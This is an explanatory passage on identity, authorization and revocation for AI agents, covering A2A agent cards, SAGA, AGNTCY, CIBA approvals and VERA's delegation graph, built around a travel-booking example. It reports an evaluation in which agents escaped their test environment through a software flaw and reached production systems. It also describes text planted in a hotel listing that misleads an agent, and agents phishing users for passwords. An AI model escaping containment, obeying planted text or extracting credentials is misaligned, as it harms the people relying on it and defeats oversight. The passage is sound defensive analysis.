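Signing a card and checking its signature are both optional. An attacker could replace a signed card with an unsigned one, so the assistant should refuse an unsigned card from a company that normally signs.

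The assistant also needs a trustworthy source for the public key. If it accepted any key that a card pointed to, a forger could sign a false card with their own key and pass the check. API7's *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* leaves the operator of the calling software to decide where to get keys, which signers to accept and what to do when a company revokes a key.

### Does an authentic card mean a safe agent?

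A valid signature shows that somebody with the travel company's key signed this card. To conclude that the agent is safe to call, Ana's employer needs three more premises:

- The company described its agent truthfully.
- The company still controls the agent.
- The agent will behave properly whatever it reads during the job.

The intruder who takes over the agent in February makes the second premise false without changing the card, so the check would still pass even if the employer repeated it every morning. Text planted in a hotel listing can make the third premise false even without an intruder.

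*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that current methods of authenticating agents check a token, a certificate or a signed card, but not the model using it, the model's instructions or what it will do next. One proposal the paper describes would add a fingerprint of the model and its software version to the agent's identity, so that changing either would make the identity invalid. That could expose an intruder who replaced the model, but it wouldn't detect planted text, which changes neither.

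AGNTCY, an open project that develops identity software for agents, puts the card inside another signed document called an Agent Badge. A company can use the badge to check who published an unfamiliar agent, but it must still decide whether to trust the issuer, as it must with a signed card.

These checks are still worth making because they stop the attack in which somebody copies a trusted card and changes the address, and they let the employer identify which company to hold responsible. But they can't replace limits on what the agent can do after the check.

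### SAGA's rules on who may make contact

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) adds such limits to an identity check. People register their agents with a central service, the Provider, and write rules about which other agents may contact those agents. Each rule allows a limited number of one-time keys.

In one example, one rule gives Alice's calendar agent 15 keys, another gives calendar agents at her company 10, and a third gives all the company's agents 25. Alice's calendar agent matches all three rules, but only the most specific one applies, so it gets 15. A key budget of minus one blocks an agent completely.

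To contact another agent, an agent asks the Provider for a key. If the rules allow the contact, the Provider supplies one key, which the two agents use to set up a shared secret. The receiving agent then issues a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The caller attaches this token to every request and must get another key from the Provider when the token runs out.

The budget roughly limits misuse. If each token allows 10 requests, an agent with 15 keys can make at most 150 requests before somebody has to renew its budget. An intruder who takes over a genuine agent gets that allowance and any unexpired tokens, and can contact everyone whose rules admit the agent. The other agents' owners can block the compromised agent, but only after they notice something is wrong.

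Syros and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack. SAGA rejected seven, including attempts to use another agent's token and to contact an agent whose rules forbade it. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token, like the compromised travel agent, and SAGA let it communicate until the token expired or reached its request limit.

SAGA's rules protect the agent that receives a call. Ana's employer could use them to control who may start a conversation with her assistant, but they don't restrict what the travel agent puts in its replies when the assistant calls first.

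SAGA adds little delay. With the two agents and the Provider on three different continents, it added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes. Trust in the Provider is a bigger concern because, in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found that a version built to withstand a compromised Provider handled only about 1% as many of the most common requests as the original.

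### Authority for every task or for one

Standing authority lets an agent act at any time and for any job, while task-bound authority covers one job and ends with it. If the travel agent has standing authority to charge hotel deposits, an intruder who takes over the agent in April can charge Ana's employer for a hotel she never asked for. Permission tied to her March trip would have ended by then.

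AGNTCY calls its system Task-Based Access Control, but it currently enforces standing authority, which isn't limited to a particular task. For each calling agent, an administrator writes rules that list tools by name, such as "gmail_find_email". Each rule allows or denies the tools it lists, and can require a person's approval.

The system checks these rules at every call, not just when it issues a token. If the administrator forbids a tool at 10:05, the next call to that tool can fail even though the agent's token is still valid. This is better than waiting for tokens to expire. But a rule that lets Ana's assistant send mail applies during every task, including those that have nothing to do with mail.

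AGNTCY proposes a separate authorization for each task. It would identify the task, list the permitted actions and resources, limit delegation and expire after a short time. Only an agent that holds a particular key could use it. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer approves the restart of one payment service, and the authorization covers only that restart. AGNTCY does not issue these authorizations yet, and a working group is still specifying the format.

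The format must also specify when an agent may reuse an authorization. Under A2A's current working draft, agents must not assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages in the same task, unless the issuer, the agent's developer or an A2A extension has defined the credential to cover them.

AGNTCY supports its case with a security evaluation at OpenAI. Agents with the legitimate goal of solving a benchmark used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment, then reached production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. AGNTCY attributes this to authority being tied to the agent rather than the task. The example is less convincing than Ana's because the agents escaped through a flaw that narrower permissions would not have fixed.

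Even a task-bound authorization can't enforce Ana's goal. The payment service can check an amount, a recipient and a task identifier, but not whether a payment helps to "arrange a trip", because that goal is written in ordinary prose. Somebody has to turn it into specific permissions first.

### Why an A2A request is hard to check

Suppose the travel company has a rule that Ana's assistant may request room searches but not paid bookings. To apply it, the company's software has to know whether a request is for a search or a booking. An MCP call makes this easy because it names the tool. An A2A message has no field for the skill the caller wants, even though the Agent Card lists the agent's skills and can set separate login requirements for each.

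If the assistant writes "Please sort out somewhere for Ana to stay", the travel agent's model decides whether that means a search or a booking. Software that checks requests before they reach the agent has only the sentence to check. It could use another language model to classify the sentence, but that model could make mistakes too. The check often has to wait until the travel agent calls a named tool, several steps later.

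AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension that would let the caller declare the operation in the message's metadata. The assistant's software might declare "search rooms", and the travel company could then refuse the message if its text appeared to ask for a booking. A declaration could only narrow what the caller was already allowed to do, because otherwise any caller could gain authority by declaring an operation.

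Nobody has registered such an extension yet. It would help an honest travel company turn away improper requests, but a compromised travel agent could ignore the declaration, so Ana's employer would still need to enforce limits in its own calendar and payment service.

### Asking Ana through a separate channel

The simplest design is for the assistant to ask Ana to approve the hotel deposit in their usual chat, but that approval can be manipulated. The assistant's model has already read the travel agent's replies, and text planted in them could lead it to describe the payment wrongly or report that Ana agreed when she didn't. Any agent that relays the request could also change it.

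The service that grants the permission should therefore ask Ana itself. Otsuka and colleagues describe a standard for this called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA:

1. The hotel agent sends its request directly to Ana's identity provider.
2. The provider sends a question to a device that Ana registered earlier, such as her phone.
3. Ana approves or refuses on that device.
4. If she approves, the provider issues a token to the hotel agent.

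The question to Ana and her answer don't pass through any agent. The hotel agent can still request too much, but Ana sees the amount and can refuse it.

AGNTCY's existing approval feature also sends a notification to a registered device, showing the calling agent, the called agent and the tool. That may be enough for restarting a server, but not for a payment, because a $200 deposit and a $2,000 one would look the same.

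AGNTCY argues that the person needs to see both the goal they originally delegated and the specific action that an agent now wants to take. Zhou and Zhang would also show what extra access the approval gives and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. For Ana, the question might look like this:

```text
YOUR TRIP, 9 TO 12 MARCH
The hotel agent, called by the travel agent, wants to charge a deposit.

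Amount:       $200
Paid to:      Harbour Hotel
Permission:   one payment, within the next 10 minutes
Alternative:  a similar room with no deposit, $15 more per night

[Approve]  [Refuse]
```

The amount, recipient and time limit should come from the data that the payment service will enforce. An agent's explanation is less reliable, since a compromised agent could describe a deposit as refundable when it isn't.

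An approval can also lose its limits after Ana gives it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to one person, but the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail server checks the credential correctly and allows the agent to email anyone. Ana would have the same problem if she approved $200 for one hotel and the resulting token permitted "payments".

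Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system that ties each approval to a standard description of the operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description, so the agent never receives a token it could use for something else.

### What happens when people get too many requests

A single trip could easily produce a dozen questions about seats, deposits and changed times. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by NIST, the US standards agency, warns that people who get too many requests develop "consent fatigue" and approve them without thinking.

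NIST compares frequent approval requests to a known attack on logins, in which an attacker keeps sending someone login requests until they approve one. An agent that asks too often could train Ana to press "allow" just to keep the work moving. The log would then record her consent to a payment she never really considered, which makes it less useful for deciding who was responsible.

The comparison is reasonable, but NIST gives no figures for how often people approve agents' requests without reading them. Ana's employer also can't use evidence from login attacks to determine how many questions per trip are too many. Otsuka and colleagues have a related concern that CIBA can't keep up with the number of actions autonomous agents take.

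*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Peng, 2026) proposes that an agent collect all the scopes a job will need and request them together, so that it asks for approval less often. Ana would answer one request, but she might have to approve a payment before anyone knew the hotel or the price. The permission would have to be broad enough to cover whatever the agents found later.

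Zhou and Zhang suggest giving the agent limited access to explore first, then asking the user to approve the plan it finds. They would also let an approval cover several related actions for as long as its conditions hold. This suits Ana's trip better. The agents could search for flights and rooms without asking her, then present one plan with the recipients and a total price. They would ask her again only if a recipient changed or the price went up.

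Frequent questions also make it easier for an agent to ask for something it shouldn't have. NIST warns that an agent could use a request for information to get a user's password and then impersonate the user. MCP's documentation advises against using its question feature for sensitive information. Ana's employer can make this rule easy to remember by never requiring her to give an agent a password.

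### Three ways to take authority back

Suppose the travel agent has a calendar token that expires at 10:30, and Ana's employer wants to withdraw it at 10:05.

| Method | What the employer does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Waits until 10:30 and refuses to renew the token | The agent keeps its access for another 25 minutes |
| Cancelling at the issuer | Tells the authorization server to revoke the token | The calendar may accept the token until it next checks with the server, and tokens obtained through an exchange may keep working |
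| Cancelling one link | Withdraws one agent's delegation to another | Other companies need reliable delegation records and prompt news of the change |

A token expires without anyone having to send a message, so expiry still works when a network fails or nobody knows about the intruder. Cancelling the token at the issuer is faster if the calendar checks with the issuer often, but a calendar that only verifies the token's signature will keep accepting it until it expires.

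Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a simple estimate of how much an agent can do with authority that somebody has already withdrawn:

```text
requests still possible = request rate x (remaining lifetime + delay)
```

The delay is how long news of the withdrawal takes to arrive. If the travel agent makes 20 requests a minute, the news takes 1 minute and an old permission lasts 5 minutes after that, the agent can make up to 120 more requests in those 6 minutes. Ana's employer can shorten the lifetimes of its own tokens, but the delay depends partly on other companies. IETF's *AAP* (2026), an individual proposal, would have organisations pass on revocations within a fixed maximum time.

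### When one of two callers withdraws

Cancelling one link is complicated when an agent has authority from more than one caller. Suppose Ana's employer also has an events assistant that organises staff conferences. Both assistants have given the travel agent permission to add events to the same company calendar, and the travel agent has passed it on to the hotel agent.

```text
employer --> office assistant --+
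                                +--> travel agent --> hotel agent
employer --> events assistant --+
```

When Ana's trip ends, the office assistant withdraws its permission. The conference bookings will stop too if the employer cancels the travel agent's credential, or if the employer's software cancels the authority of every agent below the withdrawn link, including the travel agent and the hotel agent.

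VERA, short for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, looks for other routes. It treats the delegations as a graph and compares which agents the employer's authority can reach before and after the withdrawal:

```text
agents that lose authority = agents reachable before
                             minus agents reachable after
```

Here, the employer's authority reaches all four agents before the withdrawal: the two assistants, the travel agent and the hotel agent. None of them loses it afterwards, because it still reaches them through the events assistant. If the events assistant also withdraws its permission the next day, no route remains, and the travel agent and hotel agent lose their authority.

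Software can get this wrong when both assistants withdraw at the same time. If it checks each withdrawal separately, it finds another route both times and cancels nothing, so it has to remove both links before it looks for routes. Liu and colleagues found that, in randomly generated graphs, checking simultaneous withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

Software can also cancel too little when it acts only within one company. If the travel agent got its authority only from the office assistant, the hotel agent should lose its permission as well. But another company runs the hotel agent, so a system with access only to the employer's records might never reach it.

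The two callers could also be Ana's employer and an unrelated customer, each of which has given the travel agent access to its own calendar. These are separate permissions, so if the employer withdraws its permission, the travel agent should lose access to the employer's calendar but keep access to the customer's. Separate tokens are enough to do this at the travel agent itself, and the graph is useful only for finding agents further along the chain.

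The travel agent should keep its access only if the office assistant withdrew for an ordinary reason, such as the end of a trip. If the employer suspects an intruder, it should cancel all of the travel agent's authority, because the intruder would still have the same calendar access through the events assistant's link. VERA's rule also assumes that either assistant's permission is enough. A company that requires both to agree needs a rule that ends access when either one withdraws.

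### How well VERA worked in tests

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building groups of agents, and repeated each 20 times. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had authority from several other agents. In 8 combinations, agents from different organisations shared an agent.

They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of a single link. Cancelling everything below the link gave the right result in 35.7% of cases, and cancelling only within one organisation did so in 49.0%. In 320 cases where a shared agent still had another source of authority, VERA kept the agent active every time, while cancelling everything below the link always cut it off.

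VERA gave the right result in all 1,960 cases, but the researchers used VERA's own rule to define the right result, so the perfect score is weak evidence for VERA. The other methods' failures are more informative because they show that ordinary cascades handle shared agents badly. The workflows were controlled tests, so they can't show how often companies have this problem.

The tests of VERA's signed records provide better evidence for the system itself. In the LangGraph tests, VERA rejected all 760 attempts to withdraw a link without permission or hide another source of authority. For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding those that lose authority took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed proof took just under half a second. A server does this work when it receives a withdrawal, not at every call.

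VERA does not notify servers when a permission is withdrawn. A server that hasn't been notified will keep accepting the permission, however precisely VERA has worked out who should lose it.

Some actions can't be undone. Zhou and Zhang consider a request that times out just before somebody revokes the permission behind it. If the travel agent has sent a booking and received no answer, revocation can stop it from trying again, but the hotel may already have accepted the first attempt. The employer has to ask the hotel and should count the money as spent until it gets an answer.

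### Are existing identity standards enough?

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still asking what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether an agent's identity should last for one task or longer, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026).

NIST is more definite in its August post. It argues that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, and that people should stop lending agents their own logins. It recommends short-lived, narrow tokens that work only at their intended destination. NIST says companies can already issue these tokens with OAuth and other existing standards, but it expects the standards to need further development.

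The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, also wants to build on what already exists. Its AI identity group contributed *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) to NIST's work on agent security. Otsuka and colleagues say the foundation's approach is to replace impersonation with tokens that identify both the user and the agent, and to use Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) when a person has to approve something.

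A good deal of evidence supports the stronger view that existing standards would be enough if companies applied them properly. Binding the stolen Drift tokens to keys should have made them useless to the thieves, and a narrower grant would have limited the Vercel intruder's access. Many companies can't say the standards failed them, because they haven't tried them. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities.

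Otsuka and colleagues disagree, and argue that agents need identity systems designed from first principles. They found that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that no production-ready standard lets every server verify a longer chain back to the person who started it. Companies also lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. The standard for passing authority between companies has moved closer to publication since their paper came out in April 2026, but it doesn't solve either problem.

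The existing standards are probably enough for the call from Ana's assistant to the travel agent. Her employer can identify the travel agent, give it a narrow token tied to its key, and revoke that token. The standards are not yet enough for the hotel agent, because the employer may have no reliable way to trace or cancel authority that another company passed to it.

A new identity system would not stop the February intruder either, because the intruder has the travel agent's real identity. A reader commenting on NIST's post similarly argued that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not how it uses that access. Ana's employer can limit the loss with a spending cap and a short token lifetime, but somebody still has to notice that the bookings are wrong.
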